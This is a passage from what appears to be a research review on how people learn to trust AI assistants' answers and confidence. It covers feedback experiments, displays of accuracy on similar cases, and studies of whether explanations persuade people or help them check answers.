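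Better models reduce the problem but don't remove it. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three got Monica's vehicle wrong, though they often answered the other questions correctly. GPT-5.5 answered that she had a scooter, Claude that she had a Toyota Auris, and Gemini that she had no car of her own. Anyone who had asked two of these models would have seen them disagree, which is a better warning than anything in the wording of a single answer. The models seldom decline to answer. Yona and colleagues point to a test of factual questions on which most leading models declined very few and therefore gave many wrong answers.

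People may not become more cautious after repeatedly using an unreliable assistant if they never learn which answers were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that when people received no feedback, an assistant that was wrong every time still persuaded them in 48% of conversations.

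## Learning from feedback what a model's confidence means

Feedback greatly helps people learn whether to believe an assistant in general. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who saw the correct answer after every conversation followed an always-correct assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one only 21% of the time. For rapid trust calibration, people must also learn how much to believe an answer when the system reports 60% confidence and how much when it reports 90%.

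### Fifty rounds with immediate answers

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) recruited 200 people to play 50 rounds of an online game. In each round, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right, immediately found out, and earned one cent for each correct judgement.

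The dots were a cover story. There were equally many of each colour, so nobody could check the AI by looking carefully. The game counted the AI's answers as right or wrong according to a preset pattern. The AI was right half the time, so someone who always accepted or always rejected its answer would score about 50%. Only the confidence figure was informative, and the researchers did not explain how to read it. People could score well in the first few rounds through a lucky assumption, such as that high confidence meant the AI was more likely to be right, but a rise over the 50 rounds had to come from learning.

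| AI's confidence | Typical figure when right | Typical figure when wrong | Accuracy of judgements, rounds 1–10 | Accuracy of judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the early rounds but only 19% in the late rounds. By then they also accepted 92% of its right answers, so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious.

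The reversed AI was more confident when it was wrong. Participants at first did worse than chance because they trusted its high confidence figures. They averaged 69% correct in the late rounds, but 44% of them never learned the pattern, meaning they got no more than 60% of the last 20 rounds right. In each of the other conditions, fewer than 15% failed to learn. If those who failed were guessing, the rest of the reversed group must have averaged about 84%, almost as good as the other groups.

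### How each result changes trust

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that has two changing quantities. If $c$ is the confidence the AI reports and $v$ is how likely the person thinks it is to be right, then

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The baseline trust $b$ raises or lowers the person's trust at every level of confidence. The sensitivity $w$ determines how much her trust changes when the AI's confidence changes. Someone with $b=0$ and $w=1$ takes the AI's stated confidence at face value, someone with $w=0$ ignores it, and someone with a negative $w$ trusts the AI less when its confidence is higher.

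For example, a person with a baseline of −1.1 and a sensitivity of 1 reads a reported 90% as about 75%. The reported 90% means odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of about 2.2. Adding the baseline gives 1.1, which means odds of 3 to 1, or about 75%.

After each round, she compares her expectation with the result. Let $g$ be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is $\delta=g-v$, and both quantities change in proportion to it:

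$$b\leftarrow b+\alpha_b\,\delta,\qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha_w\,\delta\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ differ between people and depend on whether the AI was right or wrong. Suppose the person in the example learns at the average rates of the overconfident group. If the AI's 90% answer is wrong, the prediction error is −0.75. Her baseline falls from −1.1 to about −1.45, her sensitivity falls slightly, and she reads the next 90% as 64%. If the answer is right, the error is only 0.25, but her sensitivity rises from 1 to 1.3 and she reads the next 90% as 86%.

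At the start, the average participant read a reported 50% as about 65%. Starting points vary, and *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people who generally trust automation expect an AI to be more accurate before they see any results. By the last round, the average baseline had fallen from 0.62 to −1.9 in the overconfident group and risen from 0.57 to 2.5 in the underconfident group.

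The model matched 75% of participants' judgements. It quantifies how some people failed to learn the reversed pattern but does not explain why. When the AI was wrong, their sensitivity changed about one thirtieth as fast as that of the people who succeeded.

The task was also easier than it sounds, because the overconfident AI was almost always right when it reported 90% confidence and almost always wrong when it reported 50%. Participants only had to find a cut-off between the two, at about 73%. They did not have to learn that 90% means 75%, which is the kind of overconfidence people usually meet. The distributions Li and Steyvers used imply an AUC above 0.99 for the first three conditions, so an ideal player would have judged correctly 97% of the time. With an AUC of 0.79, typical of the language models that Yona and colleagues reviewed, an ideal player of a similar game would be correct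 only about 72% of the time, and each result would be a much less reliable guide to what the AI's confidence meant.

Even so, the experiment qualifies the claim by Tomsett and colleagues that people in fast-changing operations have no chance to learn a system's limits. The median participant took nine minutes. Learning to read a confidence scale takes far fewer cases than learning which vehicles a service confuses, because it involves only two quantities. An analyst could practise on 50 images with known answers before using an unfamiliar service. *Belief Updating and Delegation* similarly suggests "warm-up" examples to correct people's initial expectations. Such practice would help only if the service's confidence meant the same thing in the field as in the practice set.

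### Late, vague or missing feedback

Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback comes late or not at all. Jones and colleagues point out that late or missing feedback is common. Financial advice may take years to prove good or bad, a job application can fail for many reasons besides the AI's suggestions, and some historical or personal questions never get a definite answer. People also tend to ask a chatbot about things they do not know, which makes its errors hard for them to notice.

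Researchers have rarely studied this kind of learning. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of human-AI decision-making. Only six of those studies told participants how their decisions had turned out. Most experiments may therefore underestimate how well people do when they use a system for months and see the results. If people see the results late, Li and Steyvers's game may overestimate how well they do. The participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* received no feedback, and on average they did not change how they used the AI's recommendations over time.

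Immediate feedback isn't always enough either. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 123 students answered two-option questions on science, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. With some students, GPT-4.5 argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and they saw the correct answer every time. It still persuaded 61% of them in the fifth. They knew it was unreliable, and rated how often it had been wrong at an average of 5.6 on a seven-point scale. But they had felt very unsure about the last question, with an average confidence of 21 on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone with no opinion of her own may follow an adviser she distrusts. With only two options, she could instead have chosen the opposite answer, but many of Li and Steyvers's participants never learned that kind of reversal.

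People may also learn too little from the errors they see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success. Bids averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Based on the tool's record alone, the chance was worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five, so bids fell by only 6 cents when the value fell by 20. However, participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, so doubts about their own skill may have lowered all the bids and narrowed the gap between them.

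The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, but the difference was only about one cent and was not statistically significant.

### When the model or the setting changes

People who have correctly learned to trust a system can be misled when it changes. In a study by Jones and colleagues, some students had an assistant that was right in all of the first four conversations. When it argued for a wrong answer in the fifth, it persuaded 23 of 24 students. An assistant that had been right only half the time persuaded 15 of 21.

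A chess experiment produced a longer-lasting change. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed data from 100 people who chose moves with an AI's advice over 30 trials. For one group, the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% after trial 20. These players chose good moves 69.6% of the time in trials 11 to 20, then 20.8% in the next five trials and 32.8% in the last five. The moves they chose before seeing the advice did not get worse in the same way, so the fall came from the advice.

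A player who accepted every recommendation would score about 20.8%. The partial recovery suggests that some players began to resist the advice, but ten trials were too few to show how far that resistance would go. Liu also reports that only 8.3% of players with an adequate starting score regained at least 90% of it. That figure may understate how adaptable people are, because good advice had raised their earlier scores, and a player who ignored the AI completely from trial 21 might still have fallen well short.

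Ordinary software updates can cause a milder version of the same problem, even when they improve the model. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients and makes all its errors on the 20 oldest. A doctor who has learned this follows the model for the other 80 and decides the 20 herself, getting 15 right, so the team is right about 95 patients. An update then makes the model right about all 20 of the oldest patients but wrong about 10 of the others, raising its accuracy to 90%. If the doctor keeps her old habits, the team's accuracy falls to 85%, because she accepts the model's 10 new errors and still makes 5 of her own on the oldest patients. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that developers should keep updates compatible with what users have learned to expect.

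Better calibration can also mislead an experienced user. The person who learned to read 90% as 75% has a baseline of −1.1 in log-odds. If developers correct the overconfidence, the system will report 75% for the same answers, but she will subtract 1.1 again and read it as 50%. A new user who took the figure at face value would judge the answers more accurately.

Telling people about an update should help, but only to a degree. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), in its review of earlier studies, reports that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, and that a simple notice of an update can help restore trust after failures. Restored trust is useful only if the new version deserves it. After a notice, the doctor knows that what she learned about the old version may no longer hold, but she still has to find out which parts have changed.

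Sometimes the cases change while the model stays the same. A model that an analyst has learned to trust in clear weather may report the same confidence in fog but be wrong much more often. Her experience may lead her to trust the model too much until she sees results from the new conditions.

### Performance on similar cases

A system could spare people some of this learning by showing them its record. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared several ways of doing so with 272 people, who judged whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked without an AI, and the other four saw the answers of a model that was right in 80% of cases. The first of these four saw only the answers. The second was also told the model's overall accuracy, the third also saw its confidence in each answer, and the fourth also saw both its overall accuracy and its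 accuracy on similar people.

To produce this last figure, the researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict the first model's errors. A decision tree sorts cases into groups with a series of simple questions. For each person, the display showed how often the first model had been right about others in the same group. Zhang and colleagues had used similar wording in their income experiment ("correct N times out of 10"), but their number was the model's own confidence rather than a record of its results.

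Participants practised on 10 cases and then judged 40 for payment, with feedback after every decision. The last three columns of the table compare their odds of following the AI with those of people who saw only its answer. A value of 2 means twice the odds. "Low" means below 80%, for both confidence and accuracy on similar people.

| Information shown | Accuracy | AI right | AI wrong, figure low | AI wrong, figure high |
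|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Answer only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The overall accuracy figure seems to have made people follow the AI somewhat more whether it was right or wrong, and it did not significantly improve their decisions. The two figures that varied from case to case made people more selective about when to follow it. Both of these groups were significantly more accurate than people without an AI, and their averages were slightly above the model's 80%. One reason may be that these participants were nearly as accurate as the model when they worked alone, unlike those in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so they could reasonably rely on their own judgment when the figure was low. It is less certain that the two groups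 did better than people who saw only the AI's answer. The group shown the model's accuracy on similar people was 2.5 percentage points more accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 50 people in each group.

In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) use this experiment to advise designers of medical systems. They write that the record on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The results in the table do not support this. When the AI was wrong and the figure was high, people who saw its accuracy on similar people were significantly more likely to follow it than people who saw only its answer. They were less likely to follow it than people who saw its confidence, but not significantly.

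The experiment also could not test cases where the model's confidence and its accuracy on similar people disagree, because the researchers chose the 50 people so that the two were always both high or both low. A record of past results would be most useful in those cases, for example when a model reports 95% confidence about a kind of patient it has often misdiagnosed.

The 2026 article also suggests that trust calibration develops through exposure rather than explanation, because participants decided better without reporting that they understood the AI better. But the groups all had the same number of cases and the same feedback, and differed only in the information they saw, so the differences between them are not evidence that exposure improved calibration.

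A record on similar cases also needs enough past cases with known outcomes, and a sensible definition of "similar". The decision tree in this experiment predicted whether the income model was right with only 66% accuracy. For a vehicle with new camouflage, there may be no similar cases, and a system that shows the nearest group's figure anyway could be badly misleading. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) makes the same point about feedback from any fixed set of data. It also tested teaching people an AI's weaknesses by having them debug it. Participants relied on the AI less afterwards, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses early, but their reliance did not become more appropriate.

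### Confidence in oneself

Even someone who reads the AI's confidence correctly has to compare it with her own. Suppose she feels 90% sure of her answer but is right only 70% of the time when she feels that way. If a well-calibrated AI gives a different answer with 80% confidence, she will keep her own answer when she should switch.

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in three studies that all asked people to predict incomes from census records. In the first, with 94 people, those with worse-calibrated self-confidence showed more overreliance and more underreliance.

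The second study tested three remedies on 241 people who worked without an AI. One group had to name reasons why their answer might be wrong before stating their confidence. Another could bet up to 10 coins on each answer. A third group began by judging 20 extra cases. After each case, they saw whether their confidence had matched the result, and at the end they saw a summary of their accuracy at each level of confidence. Naming reasons and receiving feedback both improved calibration, but betting did not. People found naming reasons mentally demanding. Those who received no help were the worst calibrated, yet they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the two improved groups did.

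In the third study, 117 people worked with an AI that was right in 75% of cases and displayed its confidence. About half went through the feedback session first. When they disagreed with the AI, they sided with the more confident of the two more often than the other participants did. They also showed less underreliance and gave more accurate final answers, but their overreliance was not significantly lower.

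The feedback session may have helped mainly by teaching people the task. It gave them 20 extra cases with correct answers, which the other group did not get. Their accuracy was already 78% before they saw the AI's advice and did not rise significantly afterward. The two groups also did not differ significantly in accuracy on the cases where they had first disagreed with the AI, where better-calibrated self-confidence should have helped most. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same practice and tell only one of them how well their confidence had matched their results.

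Siding with the more confident party can also lead to errors. The AI's confidence was well calibrated, but it was misleading in 7 of the 20 cases: the AI was confident but wrong in one, and unsure but right in six. In these cases, people who had received the feedback made more errors than those who had not.

Feedback on a person's own confidence requires cases with known answers, as feedback on an AI does, but what the person learns may stay useful for longer. An analyst who learns that she is usually too sure about vehicles seen at night can apply that knowledge with any AI service she uses, even after the service is updated.

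## Explanations that people can and cannot check

People need many cases to learn from feedback, but an explanation should help with even the first case they see. It helps only if it makes them better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and researchers disagree about whether and how that happens. An explanation may reveal that the model had a bad reason for its answer, such as a vehicle's camouflage. It may make the answer easier to check. Or it may just persuade people to accept the answer, whether it is right or wrong.

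### Puzzles and law-school questions

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested explanations in three experiments. In the first, 27 people solved visual puzzles by working out the pattern in a three-by-three grid of figures and choosing the missing figure from eight options. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer and then an explanation of it, and could revise their own answer after each step. The explanations were either a few lines of text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or heatmaps of the parts of the picture that most affected a neural network's output.

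Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, and seeing the explanation left it at 48.8%. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation. The explanations made people more confident in their answers without improving those answers, an effect called the "persuasion paradox".

The other two experiments compared separate groups of 20 people. One used ten hard puzzles, and the other used ten questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was right on six of the ten in every group. In the table, "recovery" means that a participant rejected a wrong AI answer and chose the right one. Cohen and colleagues give the last two figures only for some groups.

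| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Recovery when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Nothing | 53.5% | – | – |
| | Heatmap | 55.0% | – | – |
| | AI's written explanation | 57.0% | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| | Probability of each option | 60.5% | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| | AI's written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
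| | Expert's written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| | Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The recovery rates for the puzzles are consistent with the other figures. The AI was right on six puzzles in ten, so people who saw written explanations should have had an accuracy of $0.6 \times 84.2 + 0.4 \times 16.2 = 57.0\%$, and they did. But the rates are based on few decisions. Twenty people each saw four wrong AI answers, which gave 80 chances to recover in all. They recovered 13 times with written explanations and 30 times with probabilities.

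The first version of the paper reported that the differences in recovery were highly significant ($p < .001$), but its test statistics for recovery and accuracy were nearly identical, which suggests a copying error. In a revised version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the differences in recovery were no longer significant ($p = .055$). The first version concluded that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from the model's errors in visual reasoning. The revised version drops the paradox from its title and instead recommends different strategies for different tasks. A gap of 21 percentage points would still matter a great deal if it were real, but groups of 20 are too small to establish whether it is.

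The groups also did not all solve the same puzzles. Claude wrote the explanations and the neural network produced the probabilities, and the researchers picked ten puzzles for each condition so that the AI used in that condition was right on six. If the puzzles Claude got wrong were also harder for people, recovery would have been lower regardless of the display. The first experiment avoids this problem because each person saw the AI's answer before its explanation. When the AI was wrong, people's accuracy was 33.7% both before and after they saw the explanation. This result does not suggest that explanations suppress recovery, though the sample was small.

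Apart from any effect on trust, the probabilities may also have helped people who rejected the AI's answer to a puzzle choose among the seven remaining options, because the display showed which one the network ranked second.

On the LSAT questions, people who saw the AI's explanations did much better than every other group, and better than the AI's own score of 60%. Cohen and colleagues attribute the contrast with the visual puzzles to the form of the tasks. People have to translate a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes and positions, but an LSAT argument is already in words. The probabilities were less useful on the LSAT because the model, ChatGPT-5, often gave its answer a very high probability whether it was right or wrong.

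The content of the explanations may matter as much as their form. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to justify its best choice. For the LSAT, they asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about each of the four options. Readers can compare options more easily when they have an argument about each one than when they have a case for only one. The two experiments also used different models, so they cannot show which difference was responsible.

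### Evidence that explanations persuade

The strongest evidence for persuasion comes from an older and much larger study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020), in which 1,626 people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered LSAT questions. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as unaided people (84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT), so that people could not gain accuracy just by agreeing with a better AI, as they could in most earlier studies.

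All the assisted groups saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the model. For the LSAT, it was an argument adapted from a preparation book. Assisted groups beat both the AI and unaided people on every task, but explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. On beer reviews, people were 89% accurate when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% accurate when they also saw the highlighted words.

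The averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer generally raised accuracy when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the LSAT it lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, even though participants learned after every item whether they had been correct. On the book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews obvious and then learned to rely on it less.

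Another display adapted to the AI's confidence, highlighting evidence for the other answer whenever confidence was low. People agreed with the AI's low-confidence answers less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

A smaller experiment found that explanations did not help even when compared with showing the AI's answer alone. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) asked 300 people to predict incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. The explanations were short rules listing facts that were enough to determine the model's prediction. Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but the rules did not make them significantly better at telling the difference.

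Researchers have since found the same effect with language models. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. When the model was wrong, people were right 21.8% of the time if they saw only its answer and 17.2% of the time if they also saw an explanation. Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

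Persuasion alone cannot explain Cohen and colleagues' LSAT result, however. If the explanations had only made people more inclined to agree, recovery from wrong answers should have fallen, but it rose from 27.5% to 47.5%. The size of that rise is uncertain because the reported test for LSAT recovery again has the same statistic as the one for accuracy.

### Why bad reasons are hard to spot

People could resist persuasion if wrong answers came with visibly bad reasons. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, accept that this sometimes happens. For example, a doctor should be suspicious if a system diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung. However, Fok and Weld give two reasons why such cases seldom improve decisions overall.

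First, a model can give a plausible reason for a wrong prediction. Suppose a film review praises the special effects and the opening but ends by calling the film terrible, and a model classifies it as positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words really are positive, so the reader won't notice the error unless she reads the rest of the review, which she could have done without the explanation. Zhang and colleagues' income charts had a similar weakness, because marital status looked like a sensible reason whether the model's confidence was high or low.

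Second, a model can give a bad reason for a correct answer. A person who rejects the answer because of the reason makes an error she would otherwise have avoided. If she disregards only the reason, she must still solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation has saved her no time.

Experts also have trouble judging from an explanation whether an AI's answer is correct. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI agents. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw two AI answers with confidence figures and explanations, and then settled on a final one. The researchers measured 57 features of the explanations to see which predicted that an AI answer was correct and which predicted that the team would choose it. Good predictors of correctness included how well the explanation showed an understanding of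 the question (76% accurate by itself) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). The players' choices instead followed surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations (70%). Only one feature, whether the explanation relied on evidence from the question, was among the best predictors of both.

Some evidence supports the hope that explanations expose bad reasoning. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, cites a 2025 study by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations improved people's judgement of their own knowledge and their decisions about what to delegate. According to Koch, this happened when the explanations made it easy to see how the person's reasoning differed from the model's. This condition is stricter than just supplying a reason, and it requires the person to have some reasoning of their own to compare.

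### Making answers cheaper to check

One question in the quiz tournament asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. An AI agent answered carbon, with 93% confidence. The method in its explanation was right, but the arithmetic was wrong. Boron has atomic number 5 and fluorine 9, so the answer is number 7, nitrogen. Anyone who knows the two numbers can find the mistake in seconds, without judging how the agent works or how reliable it is.

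In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefit of being right. In many experiments, reading the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, so people either do the task or just accept the answer. On this view, overreliance is partly a choice, and explanations should reduce it when they make checking the answer much easier than doing the task.

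One experiment tested whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI by asking 340 people to find which of four maze exits could be reached. A simulated AI that was right 80% of the time helped them by highlighting a path to its chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Highlighting made no notable difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes, but clearly reduced it on the largest, which had 50 squares on each side. Checking whether a path crosses a wall is faster than solving a maze of that size.

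Further experiments separately varied the effort of checking an answer and the reward for a correct one. When the explanation was a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong answers than with highlighting, and about as many as with no explanation. When the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of 15 people accepted a wrong answer in about 45 chances overall, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. In another experiment, with 114 people, overreliance was lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent.

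The mazes suit the theory unusually well because every wrong answer came with a visible error that took no special knowledge to find. A real model may give a wrong answer whose explanation contains no visible error. Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments therefore show that people will use an easy check when they have one, but not how often real explanations provide one.

Fok and Weld argue more generally that explanations improve a decision only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer. They compare the maze with computer science problems that have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. Most decisions that researchers study cannot be checked this way. For example, nothing in a defendant's record can confirm that he will reoffend, because the outcome also depends on events that have not happened yet.

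Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, the team outperformed both the person and the AI alone. The team did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people had done as well with only the AI's answer and confidence. This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when they already knew the results. A measure of verifiability that did not depend on their judgement, such as the time people need to check an answer, would make the pattern more convincing.

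Fok and Weld count the expert arguments in Bansal and colleagues' LSAT task as explanations that don't let people verify an answer. Cohen and colleagues found only a modest improvement with arguments from the same source, but the improvement was large with ChatGPT-5's explanations of the same kind of question. Whether people can check an answer evidently depends on how the explanation is written as well as on the task.

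Fok and Weld also make a testable prediction about a maze with three exits, where a person must decide which exit is closest. Showing only the path to the AI's chosen exit would not help much, because the person would still have to find the other two paths. Showing the shortest path to each exit should make the comparison easy. ChatGPT-5's comments on every LSAT option resemble the second explanation.

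### Evidence without a verdict

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the maze experiments, but newer work on factual questions supports their main idea. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, when the model was wrong, people who saw its answer with sources were right 31.8% of the time, compared with 21.8% for people who saw only the answer. Adding an explanation to the sources lowered the figure to 23.1%. People also spent longer on the task when they had sources, especially when the answer was wrong. A review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), concludes from these results that features that make checking easier have different effects from features that make an answer look more authoritative.

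Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, separated these features further. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence figure. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups and looked at the 280 sentences about which the assistant was least confident. Its verdicts on these were 60.5% accurate, which was worse than unaided people did.

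People shown only search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the assistant's hidden verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was correct, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Showing one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" neither helped nor hurt.

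Quotations help a person judge the sentence but do not describe why the assistant reached its verdict, so they are not quite explanations in the usual sense. That may be an advantage, because the assistant can misread a good source, and a person who sees only the source may still read it correctly.

In a later round, people drawn from the same pool were more accurate without help, scoring 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer improved their judgements of the difficult sentences, and the full display with verdict and confidence now made them significantly less accurate overall. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers need to adapt the assistance as people's skill changes.

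### Explanations that misdescribe the model

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output. Many explanations in these experiments were not meant to be faithful. Vasconcelos and colleagues simulated their AI, and the expert LSAT arguments came from people who had no part in the model's predictions. The experiments show how people respond to arguments for an answer, whatever produced it.

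Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful to how the system reached its answer. A person may guess a solution by intuition and then find a proof, which establishes that she is right without describing how she got there. Conversely, a complete list of the weights in a large linear model is perfectly faithful but useless for checking one prediction. Fok and Weld grant that faithful explanations may help people build a better mental model of the system over time.

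How much faithfulness matters therefore depends on what the person wants to learn. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes attempts to make people consider the evidence themselves from attempts to help them understand the system and its reliability. An unfaithful explanation can still serve the first purpose if it contains a checkable argument, but it defeats the second. People are safest treating a chatbot's explanation of its answer as an argument to check, not as a record of what happened inside the model.

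A faithful explanation can also be uncertain. LIME, the technique used to highlight words in the reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study, estimates each word's influence by deleting words at random and recording how the model's output changes. A different set of random deletions may produce a different ranking of the words. More computation reduces this kind of uncertainty.

A deeper kind of uncertainty about explanations remains when the training data do not determine which reason a model should learn. Suppose that in a hospital's records every patient who smoked also had a cough, and nobody else did. A network that uses only the cough and a network that uses only smoking will fit these records equally well. In an ensemble with five networks of each kind, all ten will give the same answer for patients like these, so the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty about the answer will be low. But its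 members have two incompatible explanations, and an average that gives half the credit to each factor describes none of them. A doctor would learn more from a display showing that five networks relied on the cough and five on smoking, because she could then expect them to disagree about a patient who coughs but has never smoked. Tomsett and colleagues had something like this in mind when they suggested attaching uncertainty estimates to explanations.

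### Explaining the uncertainty

A system can explain why it is unsure instead of explaining its answer. Antorán and colleagues introduced a method for this, called CLUE, in *Getting a CLUE* (2020). It finds a small change to the input that would make the model more certain. Most other counterfactual explanations identify a change that would lead to a different answer, such as the extra income that would get a loan approved.

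The method needs a second network that has learned what realistic inputs look like. This network turns a short code $z$ into an input $x(z)$. Starting from the uncertain input $x_0$, CLUE searches for the code that minimises, in simplified form,

$$H\bigl(y\mid x(z)\bigr)+\lambda\,d\bigl(x(z),x_0\bigr).$$

The first term is the model's uncertainty about the altered input. The second is the distance between that input and the original, and $\lambda$ determines how strongly the search favours small changes. Searching over codes keeps the result realistic. A search over individual pixels might instead find meaningless specks that make the model certain.

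Comparing the two inputs shows where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose a model is unsure about a patient whose record gives an impossible blood pressure, but would be certain if the figure were normal. The doctor can see that she should check that entry. If she saw only an uncertainty of 0.4, she would know to be careful but not what to check.

Antorán and colleagues tested whether people could use these comparisons to predict when a model would be uncertain. Participants saw a pair of records from law-school or criminal-justice data, one uncertain and one certain, then judged whether the model would be certain about a new record. They were right 82.2% of the time when CLUE had produced the certain record, 62.2% when a person had chosen it, and 61.7% when the researchers had picked it at random. They did worst, at 52.8%, when the certain record came from a simpler method that assumes uncertainty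 changes linearly with the input.

This is good evidence that people can learn something about a model's uncertainty from examples, but only indirect evidence about reliance. A system that computes its uncertainty can display it for every case, so people do not normally need to predict it. The experiment also did not measure whether knowing the source of the uncertainty helped anyone reject a wrong output or supply the missing information.

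One counterfactual can also give the false impression that there is only one way to resolve the doubt. A badly written digit might become a clear 4 with one small change and a clear 9 with another. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) extends CLUE to find several different changes within a set distance of the original, and adds a version that summarises the changes for a whole group of uncertain inputs. These explanations depend on a sound uncertainty estimate, because CLUE has no uncertainty to explain when a model is confidently wrong.

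### When explanations help people reject errors

The maze and fact-checking results suggest that an explanation helps when it contains signs of the error, the person knows enough to recognise them, and looking for them takes less effort than solving the problem. The effect of the 50-cent bonus shows that people also need a reason to make that effort. Quiz players, who were experts and strongly wanted to win, met most of these conditions. They abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an AI's explanation cited specific clues in the question. This is a correlation, so better agents or easier questions might account for some of the difference.

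When a person rejects an AI's wrong answer, the result depends on her own ability. Fok and Weld imagine two people who classify images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations always let both people tell whether it is right. Alone, one person is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. They accept the AI's correct answers and classify the remaining 90% of images themselves, so the first reaches $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 82\%$ and the second $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 55\%$. The second person still gets 45% of the images wrong, even though she rejects every wrong answer from the AI.

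## Drug prescribing and the difference between ignorance and ambiguity

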